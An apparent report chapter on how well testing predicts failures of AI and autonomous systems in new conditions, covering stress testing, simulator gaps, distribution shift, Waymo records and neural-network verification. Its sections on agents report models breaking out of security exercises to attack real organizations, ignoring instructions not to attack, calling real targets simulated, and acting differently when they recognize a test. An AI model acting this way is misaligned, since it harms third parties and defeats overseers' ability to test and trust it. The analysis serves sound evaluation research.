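Engineers who want to fix a system need examples of how it fails, preferably ones that might really happen. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that searches for the most likely path to a failure. At each time step, an optimizer chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. The simulator moves everything forward one step and returns the probability of that disturbance. At the end of the run it also reports whether a failure occurred and, if not, how close the run came to one. The optimizer's score for a run of T steps is

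log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T + B if the run ends in failure

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T − d if it does not

Here p₁ is the probability of the first disturbance, B is a large bonus and d is the distance by which the run missed a failure. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most likely one scores highest. For example, a failure caused by disturbances with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 has a probability of 0.008, so it scores higher than one with 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, which has a probability of 0.005. The optimizer repeats this thousands of times and gradually favors disturbances that have led to high scores. It doesn't require access to the system's inner workings, so it can test a neural network as readily as a handwritten program.

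Lee and colleagues used an automated search to find failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They ran the search for 2,000 iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters, and it found failures in 18 of them. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no failures.

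The researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble, and the optimizer chose the maneuvers, so the 18% is not a failure rate. A later version of ACAS X was tested in about 6 million encounters simulated from a statistical model of US air traffic, and it had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000.

In one of the failures, three aircraft received conflicting messages about who should climb, and the system gave them all the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures required a pilot to accelerate suddenly toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues judged these even less likely than the simulator's probabilities implied, because the simulator left out the early traffic alerts that make pilots more careful. In some ways, the simulator also made collisions easier to avoid than they are in reality,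 since its sensors had no noise and its pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay.

A failure found in simulation proves that the simulated system fails in the simulated surroundings, and anyone with the simulator can replay it. How much it proves about the real system depends on which parts were simulated. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Autoware sometimes got stuck in a small roundabout after another car edged in. The tests ran the actual driving software, so this was a real bug, and the developers fixed it. If a crash depended on simulated tire grip or fog, testers would need to confirm it on a track.

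A search shows much less when it finds no failure than when it finds one. For the 82 encounters where the search found none, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the optimizer had missed one. Their algorithm would find the best path if it ran forever, but nobody knows how close it gets in 2,000 iterations. The binomial calculation can't give an upper limit on the failure rate from those attempts, because they are not a random sample of missions.

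The outcome also depends on the optimizer. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, note that an optimizer rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never reach a failure. With a different algorithm, they found failures in simulated pedestrian crossings where other learning methods had not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that one type of optimizer found likelier failures than another, so "the most likely failure" means the most likely one found so far. Ruling out failures throughout a model requires a proof. A later section compares one such proof with 1.5 million random simulations of a collision-avoidance system.

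### Predicting failures from edited images

Building a realistic simulator for a camera-based system can take months. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) instead edited real photographs to predict a policy's success rate in conditions where nobody had run it. The policy, a learned function that turns camera images into movements, controlled a robot arm that picks up objects.

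First, an image generator changes ordinary photographs according to an instruction, such as adding a person near the table. It makes four versions of each, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all. The researchers then look at the policy's internal representation of each edited image, which is a list of numbers, and measure how far it lies from those of ordinary images. They flag the image as unusual if the distance exceeds a threshold. Both policies in the study succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, so the threshold was set to flag about 35% of ordinary images. The prediction for a new condition is

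predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images flagged

If blue lighting causes the method to flag 80% of the images, for example, the predicted success rate is 20%.

Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for two policies in twelve conditions, including colored lights, new backgrounds, unfamiliar objects and a change in table height. They ran at least 20 real trials for each policy in each condition, more than 500 in total. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured performance were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Changing the table's height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing nearby made little difference, results that would have been hard to guess.

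Some of the error came from the measurements. With only 20 trials per condition, even perfect predictions would differ from the measured rates by up to 9 points on average. That could explain most of the first policy's error but at most about half of the second's.

The method mainly assumes that a policy tends to fail on images that are unusual for it. No theorem supports this, but the researchers tested it on conditions absent from the policies' training, which is very rare in this field. For a claim about another new condition, the relevant sample size is 12, the number of conditions, not 500. The researchers also chose those conditions themselves. The average error was 10 points, but the error in any single case could be much larger.

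Someone could apply the same procedure to the vehicle detector by adding snow to its summer photographs. This would put a number in the empty row, but the procedure's record on twelve changes around a laboratory table is weak support for a prediction about winter landscapes. The edits also have flaws. When the generator changed the lighting, it left the shadows as they were. The method also cannot test changes that don't show in a photograph, such as heavier objects.

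Rough predictions can still help researchers decide where to use limited trials and collect training data. The researchers collected about an hour of new training data in each of the three conditions where one policy was predicted to perform worst. After further training, the policy's success rate rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other lighting and backgrounds for which they had collected no new data.

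### Measuring the gap between simulator and reality

The most direct way to measure a simulator's error is to run the same trial twice, once in the simulator and once in reality. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use such pairs to correct a large number of cheap simulations. In its simplest form, their estimate of real performance is

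average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 700 simulated trials. In 60 further trials, each run in both the simulator and reality, it succeeds 75% of the time in the simulator and 60% in reality. Subtracting this 15-point gap from 80% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 65%. The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is badly biased, and the method also provides a valid confidence interval.

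The savings were modest. In one experiment, adding 700 simulations to 60 pairs of real and simulated trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The method used over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone would have needed for the same interval, and just over 20% fewer with another policy. Adding simulations helps only up to a point, because the correction still depends on the 60 real trials. It also helps only if the difference between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If both scores vary equally, the correlation between them must be above one half. The average correlations were 0.72 and 0.59 in these two experiments. In a third, the average was about −0.05, and the simulations didn't help.

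The correction is valid only for the population that supplied the real trials. Badithela and colleagues sampled from about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and took the extra simulated objects from a different collection that they had filtered for similarity, so the assumption held only approximately. For the detector, the method could get more information from a small number of winter flights, but without any, there would be no pairs from which to calculate a correction for snow.

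Engineers can also try to carry a bound on the gap into the final claim. Suppose that no event's probability in reality differs from its probability in the simulator by more than r. Then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + r

With a simulated failure rate of 0.1% and an r of 2%, the real rate is at most 2.1%. Almost all of that comes from r, so running more simulations would barely lower the bound. A bound of about one in a million would require r to be about that small too. Confirming that r is this small from real trials alone would take millions of them, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

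An assumption about smoothness can reduce the data required. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a mathematical model and the average behavior of a randomized simulator, at every state and control input, with a stated probability. The method measures the difference at sampled points and assumes a limit on how quickly it can change between them. Suppose the models differ by at most 2 centimeters at the sampled speeds, and this difference changes by at most 1 centimeter for each change of 1 meter per second in speed. If every speed is within 0.5 meters per second of a sample, the models differ by at most 2.5 centimeters at any speed. Because the samples come from a simulator, the bound only compares two models, and extending it to a real vehicle would require measurements from that vehicle.

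*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety guarantee that accounts for the gap between generated and real prediction errors. A simulated car predicts how other vehicles will move, and a model similar to an image generator produces examples of how wrong those predictions might be in the current surroundings. The car keeps a safety margin based on those examples, plus an extra amount that grows with r, here the assumed distance between generated and real errors. If r is at least as large as the true distance and the car can always find a plan that respects the margin, it avoids collisions with at least the chosen probability.

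They acknowledge that nobody can know r without prior knowledge. They estimate it from data on the current surroundings when they have some, and otherwise combine data from the most similar surroundings they have seen. In their tests, five unseen environments alternated with five that had supplied training data, and the car met its 90% target in all ten. The tests ran entirely in a simulator, so the "real" data were simulated too. The approach might work for moderate snow if the detector's developers had data from both light and deep snow. If they had only snowless flights, the most similar surroundings would be bare ground, and the estimate of r would omit the effects of snow.

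## Records of tested systems meeting new conditions

Some systems have already encountered conditions that their tests left out. Records of what happened range from a general's remark about a single trial to crash counts over hundreds of millions of miles.

### A missile detector with a different sensor

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. The news site Defense One published his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well in perfect conditions with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanted angle. It then received data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson put its accuracy on that data at "maybe about 25 percent".

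The second sensor's data were a new condition, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from the account which change mattered most. The account is also weak evidence about the size of the loss in accuracy, because Simpson gave no accuracy figure for the first sensor and no number of images, and the Air Force published no data. If the program was right on 5 images out of 20, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 9% to 49%. If it was right on 250 out of 1,000, the range would be 22% to 28%.

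The 90% in the headline was the program's own estimate of how often it was right, not a test score. Simpson said the program "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". In 2026 Air Force Times described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

Many classifiers calculate their confidence by comparing the scores they give to the possible answers. With two possible answers, a lead of 2.2 points becomes a confidence of e^2.2 / (e^2.2 + 1), or 90%. This arithmetic works on any image, including one from a sensor that supplied no training data. Developers can adjust the scores so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, but they have to do it with the data they have, and the match may not survive a change of sensor. Discarding low-confidence answers would therefore have been little protection in the Air Force trial. (Detectors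 of unfamiliar input, discussed later, try to provide a better warning.)

According to Pentagon data from a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Air Force Times, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Once someone has measured accuracy in bad weather, more frequent bad weather changes only the mix of tested conditions. Suppose that a fifth of the images behind the 60% figure showed bad weather and that Maven was right on 30% of those. It must then have been right on 67.5% of the others, and its average would fall to about 49% in a campaign with bad weather half the time. The reported figures are second-hand and come without sample sizes, so they are better evidence that bad weather lowers accuracy than of how much it does.

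### Accuracy on data from another place or time

Academic studies provide much better measurements, mostly on tasks with lower stakes. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure, so the new photographs should have come from the same population as the old ones. But the classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set.

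Much of that loss came from a subtle flaw in how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set. They matched new images to old ones by how often human labelers agreed with the label, but estimated this rate from a small number of votes. Some images scored high only because a few labelers happened to agree, so the new set ended up with more hard images than the old one. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Even experts trying to resample the same population can produce a test set different enough to change the measured accuracy.

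Larger changes in conditions tend to reduce accuracy more. WILDS, a set of benchmarks from 2021, includes a task in which a model names the type of building or land use in a satellite image. A model trained on images taken before 2013 was right about 60% of the time on other images from those years and 53% of the time on images from 2016 onward. On the later images from Africa, it was right only 32% of the time. The later images had a different mix of regions and building types and probably also included kinds of building that the model had never seen, so the drop in accuracy combines the effects of two kinds of untested condition.

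John Miller and colleagues looked for a pattern in such losses in *Accuracy on the Line*, also from 2021. They tested many models on pairs of datasets, one similar to the training data and one from a different source. Models that did better on the first usually did better on the second, and on a suitable scale the results fell close to a straight line:

z(new accuracy) = a + b × z(old accuracy)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. Suppose that one other vehicle detector is right on 90% of snowless images and 60% of snowy ones, and a second is right on 95% and 70%. The line through these two points, after conversion by z, predicts that the detector with 97.1% accuracy on snowless images will be right on about 76% of snowy ones. Finding a and b requires collecting and labeling snowy images, but the line can then predict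 each new detector's accuracy on snowy images without testing it on them.

The prediction depends on the new detector falling on the same line as the others. Miller and colleagues found exceptions. In one, models that spotted tumors in tissue slides with almost the same accuracy at the original hospitals differed widely in accuracy at a new one. In 2025 Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues showed that the line can also result from averaging over different groups of images. In widely used benchmarks, they found large groups, sometimes more than half of the shifted test set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. This can happen when models rely on a clue that works only in familiar conditions. Identifying cars as dark rectangles on pale gravel, for example, may make a detector more accurate in summer but cause it to miss snow-covered cars in winter.

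The straight line is therefore a useful working guess for choosing between detectors, but it's much weaker support for a guarantee about how one detector will perform in one kind of weather.

### Waymo's average and a citywide blackout

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has one of the largest public records of any system with learned components. According to the company's September figures, its cars drove 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). Waymo describes this as an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, against roughly 1,026 for human drivers. The company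 puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human figure. The size of the advantage depends more on which human drivers are used for comparison than on chance. The study is strong evidence that Waymo is less likely than a human driver to crash on the next ordinary trip in the same places, which is a new draw.

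A fleet's average crash rate is weaker evidence about any particular place than about the fleet as a whole. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception to the good average. A fleet could drive 5% of its miles in a city where it crashed as often as human drivers do and still average 1.28 crashes per million miles, if it crashed 1.13 times per million miles elsewhere.

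On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at about the same time that the staff fell behind and some cars were left waiting.

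Individual cars had met dark signals before, but the fleet had never met thousands of them at once. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 20 arrive each minute, almost none have to wait. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after half an hour a new request has 1,500 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, but any shared service with limited capacity behaves roughly this way. The formula for a changed mix, which worked for day and night images, assumes that the error rate within each condition stays the same when that condition's share grows. Here the delay at each dark signal depended on how many other cars had reached one, so no number of trials with one car at a time would have revealed the problem.

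The blackout would hardly show in the crash statistics. A car standing still at an intersection adds nothing to the injury count, however many people it delays. Even if the cars had driven 100,000 miles that day with ten times the human rate of injury crashes, they would have added only about four crashes to the 185. Ordinary miles include almost no large disruptions, so assessing how the fleet would handle an earthquake requires evidence from such disruptions.

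### Agents that left the exercise

Developers increasingly use general-purpose language models as agents, which carry out long tasks by operating software tools. Since the Pentagon's test manual doesn't cover generative AI, the most detailed public evidence about how such agents behave outside their test conditions comes from developers and a British government institute. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs of its Claude models. A fourth, from January, came to light in August. In each case the model was doing a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

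The three incidents in the original review comprised six runs, or about 4 in every 100,000. That average is little help in predicting what an agent will do when it has an open connection and a task it can't complete within the rules. Anthropic later simulated this situation and found that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably too high, because the AI system that ran each simulation tried to provoke bad behavior. Nobody knows how often agents face such tasks in ordinary use, but the results suggest that the average was low because the situation rarely arose. The situation was also new to Anthropic's safety tests, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and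 had no permitted solution.

One of the incidents also shows that a single run can misrepresent a model's typical behavior. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognized in its reasoning that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from that same point many times, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the repetitions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar during its own tests in July, though here the testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The binomial calculation puts the rate for runs of that kind at roughly 10% to 36%. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that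 when AISI disclosed the incident in August, its researchers did not yet know to what extent the agent had mistaken the real world for a fictional test.

AISI then replayed the most serious run with every response from the outside world simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the person it was about to harm was real and not part of the exercise. After 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every sample. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they stopped the task and asked, the model usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope.

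Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently took actions that, when asked, they said would cause real harm. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on how the question was worded. For testers, answers to questions and actions during a long task are therefore samples from different populations. If a model correctly answered 3,000 questions about what it should do, testers could put an upper limit of one in 1,000 on its rate of wrong answers, but that limit would not apply to its actions after ten hours of failing at a task.

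### When a model recognizes a test

A vehicle detector gives the same answer to the same image whether the image comes from a tester or a flight. But a language model's input usually contains much more than the task, including file names, dates, and the style of the messages it receives. Some of these details can reveal that the task is a test, and the model may then act differently. In that case, being tested is itself a condition of every trial that ordinary use does not share.

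Let t be the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, h its rate of harmful behavior in those runs, and g its rate in the rest. Testers observe

t × h + (1 − t) × g

In real use, the rate of harm is close to g unless the model often mistakes real work for a test. Suppose a model never does harm when it recognizes a test, recognizes 90% of tests, and does harm in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognize. Testers will see a rate of 1%, a tenth of the rate to expect in use. If the model recognizes every test, the results don't depend on g, so they are compatible with any value of it, just as the detector's 1,000 images are compatible with any error rate in snow.

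Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each model tried to carry out the most serious unsanctioned step. They also searched each model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting, for signs that it suspected a test of its conduct. Mythos 5 attempted the step in 60% of runs, and its chain of thought showed suspicion in 2%. The newer Anthropic models showed suspicion far more often and attempted the step far less, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The researchers concluded that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better conduct, because better recognition of tests might explain it.

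For recognition to explain the whole drop from 60% to 1%, Opus 5 would have to recognize about 98% of the tests, assuming it behaved as badly as Mythos 5 whenever it failed to recognize one and did no harm otherwise. If it recognized half of them, an observed rate of 1% would imply that it did harm in only 2% of the tests it didn't recognize (g). These calculations assume that the tests a model recognizes are no more tempting than the others, which may be false. Researchers also can't directly measure the share of tests a model recognizes (t). Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in 2% of its runs, but when asked afterwards, it correctly identified the purpose in 45% of cases. The true share could be well above 2%, but it could also be well below 45%, because some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question.

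Some evidence of improvement comes from less artificial material. Anthropic put other models at decision points in the records of the real incidents and sampled their next step. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, a fresh sample of Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, compared with about 85% for Mythos 5.1 and 100% for Opus 5. However, at a decision point from the internal research model's incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did about 75% of the time. Sampling a single step after another model's actions is also a poor substitute for testing a model on a whole task.

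A low rate can have other causes. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, never attempted the final step in AISI's exercises, but when it stopped short, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle. It might attempt the step in an environment where the step was easier. Mythos 5 also cited a practical obstacle as the main reason in most of the runs where it stopped, so even its 60% rate could rise.

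Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use because they suspect their surroundings are fake. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, the model said in every run with severe harm that at least part of the situation was not real. It was correct, and a model might behave better in a real situation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the final step in 32% of AISI's exercises, but it said in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated. Its rate in real use could be much lower, or similar if it also dismisses real surroundings as fake.

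In the original incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems and people as simulated, often for reasons that the evidence didn't support. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and attributed the incidents mainly to the configuration error. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model states it is in a simulation.

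## Mathematical proofs about a neural network's outputs

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network meets a specification for every input in a region. It looks for either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the region for which the specification fails. If it finds neither in the time allowed, it reports "unknown".

Such proofs are possible because a trained network is a fixed formula. Many networks consist of weighted sums and a simple function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

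ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit is active if its input z is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed set of active units, the whole calculation is linear and easy to analyze. Verification is difficult because different inputs in the region activate different units.

### Checking a network with two units

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, which can each take any value between −1 and 1:

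y = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

The specification is that y never exceeds 3. Trying inputs one by one could never prove this, because there are infinitely many.

The simplest method, bound propagation, carries the limits on the inputs through the network layer by layer. The sum a + b lies between −2 and 2, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's output has the same limits, so y is at most 4. That limit is correct but too high to settle the question. The calculation allows both units to output 2 at once, but the first outputs 2 only when a and b are both 1, and the second then outputs 0.

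Splitting the region according to which units are active gives a better answer:

| a + b | a − b | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2a | 2 |
| positive | zero or negative | a + b | 2 |
| zero or negative | positive | a − b | 2 |
| zero or negative | zero or negative | 0 | 0 |

In every case y is at most 2, so it never exceeds 3. The true maximum is 2, which the network reaches at a = 1 and b = 0.

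A network with 300 units could have up to 2^300 such cases. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them individually by calculating a bound for a group of cases and splitting the group only if the bound is too weak. For example, if the first unit is inactive, y equals the output of the second unit and can't exceed 2, so the second unit's active and inactive cases don't need to be checked separately.

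Better bounds also reduce the splitting. When z is between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with this line gives

y ≤ (a + b)/2 + 1 + (a − b)/2 + 1 = a + 2 ≤ 3

Here b cancels out, so the method partly accounts for how the two units depend on each other. This proves the specification without splitting, although proving that y never exceeds 2.5 would still require splitting.

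All these methods are sound, because none of them produces a limit below the true maximum. A method is complete if it can also prove every true property, given enough time. Bound propagation alone is not complete, because the first calculation above could not prove that y stays below 3. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, because splitting on every unit leaves only linear cases. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that accepts a property whenever its search finds no counterexample is also complete, because it accepts every true property. Such a program is not sound, however, because it will accept some false properties too.

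### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily lets them disagree. In the example above, it might begin its search for a counterexample at a = b = 1 with both units' outputs set to 2. The second unit's input is 0, so its output should also be 0. Reluplex corrects such disagreements one at a time, and splits a unit into active and inactive cases only if corrections fail to resolve them. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that splitting is often unnecessary. However, Katz and colleagues also showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, and computer scientists generally expect the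 time needed for the hardest instances of such problems to grow exponentially with size.

Katz and colleagues ran their main test on 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An annual competition between verifiers now includes 186 questions about these networks, based on the ten properties used in that test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of about two minutes per question.

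The field has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools, and the 2026 competition ranked 13. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six of the 24 benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

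| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet photo classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

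The 94% covers benchmarks that participants voted to include, so it is not the share of practical questions that verifiers can answer. The sentence filters supply almost a third of the instances, and without them the 94% falls to 91%. On 60 instances that the organizers chose to span a wide range of difficulty, α,β-CROWN solved 38.

A deliberately simple entry shows how much the more advanced methods contribute. It searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

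### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, the largest network in the competition. The properties range from allowing a single pixel to change to allowing changes to all 150,528 input values. Fifteen of the proofs took less than half a minute each and the other three took about 18 minutes, probably because they involved many more pixels. If only a few pixels can change, and only slightly, most units stay active or stay inactive across all the allowed inputs, so the verifier has to split few of them into separate cases.

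The vision transformers are roughly 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 77 of 200 instances in which every pixel value could change by one brightness level. Transformers also multiply quantities that each depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound tightly. The benchmark's creators removed images that a simple method could verify, so the 123 successes understate how many ordinary images a verifier could handle.

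Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 in about a second each. That may be a real advance, but this benchmark would rarely expose a wrongly reported proof, because its creators had also removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples. The organizers penalized ACT for 10 answers on other benchmarks.

Language models use the same transformer design on a much larger scale. Several published models have reached a trillion parameters, which is about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 has and more than 10 million times as many as these vision transformers have. Competition results are therefore no evidence that anyone can prove comparable properties of a deployed language model.

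Size is one obstacle, and specifying a region of language is another. For the sentence filters, researchers generated paraphrases of a sentence, used an existing language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier checks that a small network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. It doesn't check the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The 662 counterexamples are hard to interpret, because each is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any real sentence.

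### Regions around known images

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a known one. Developers can train networks to make such proofs easier. One network in the competition was right on 83.5% of 10,000 small test photographs. For 66.0% of them, α,β-CROWN proved that the network stayed right if every pixel value changed by up to two brightness levels. The verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. For changes of up to eight levels, a network of the same design was right on only 57.2% of images and provably robust on 35.5%.

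Each of those proofs is a theorem, but the 66.0% comes from counting results in a sample. Like any other test score, it supports a claim about new photographs only if they come from the same population as the sample. To prove the result for a particular new photograph, someone would have to run the verifier again, which might take many minutes, too long for use on a drone.

Proofs about existing photographs rarely cover even the next frame of the same video. If the drone moves enough to shift a truck by one pixel, values along the truck's outline may change by dozens of levels, but the proof allows a change of only two. Snow can brighten a road from 60 to 220, which is 80 times the permitted change, so a proof about the summer photograph doesn't cover the snowy one.

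Local robustness is still useful against an adversary who makes tiny changes to an image to fool the network. Trying to prove it can also expose weaknesses that an accuracy score would miss. The traffic-sign classifiers correctly classified 82% to 96% of German test signs. Yet in 45 instances that allowed changes of 1 to 15 levels per pixel, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 and proved robustness in none.

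The competition also includes a much reduced object detector from the YOLO family, the same family as one of the Swedish vehicle detectors. The specification requires that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 instances. However, the images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and a full drone image has more than 700 times as many pixels. The specification also allows the detector to report vehicles that aren't there.

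Researchers have tried to specify regions that correspond better to physical changes. One benchmark covers every view from a camera that moves or turns slightly in a room. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its region is a range of the generator settings that control how far the digits slant. Several tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8.

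In principle, the vehicle detector's developers could do the same with a generator that adds snow. If the verifier could handle networks of that size, the proof would cover every image the generator produces from the chosen settings. Snow would then be partly covered by the specified region instead of being an entirely new condition. But the proof would apply to real snow only if the generator could produce images like those the drone will film. As with simulators, checking this requires photographs of real snow.

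### Certificates from random noise

Branch and bound becomes too slow for many large networks. Randomized smoothing can work on networks of any size because it uses only their answers, but its guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. It replaces the original network with a smoothed version, which gives each image the answer that the original gives most often when random noise is added to that image. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

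In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how far such an answer extends. Suppose the original network gives its most common answer on at least a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then the smoothed network gives the same answer on every image within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve, as z did in the formula for accuracy on new data. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest). Changing the image shifts its cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the old and new clouds overlap heavily, the network must give each answer in similar proportions on both. Within the distance R, the share of the most common answer can't fall below one half.

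Nobody knows p exactly, but the calculation for a clean test record gives a lower limit. If the detector reports a vehicle on all of 1,000 noisy copies, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. With σ at 0.25, R is about 0.62. The same result on 100,000 copies would raise R only to about 0.95.

A computer draws the noise here, so the assumption of independent random trials holds almost by construction. The confidence level applies to each image separately, so among 1,000 certificates at 99.9% confidence, about one could be false on average.

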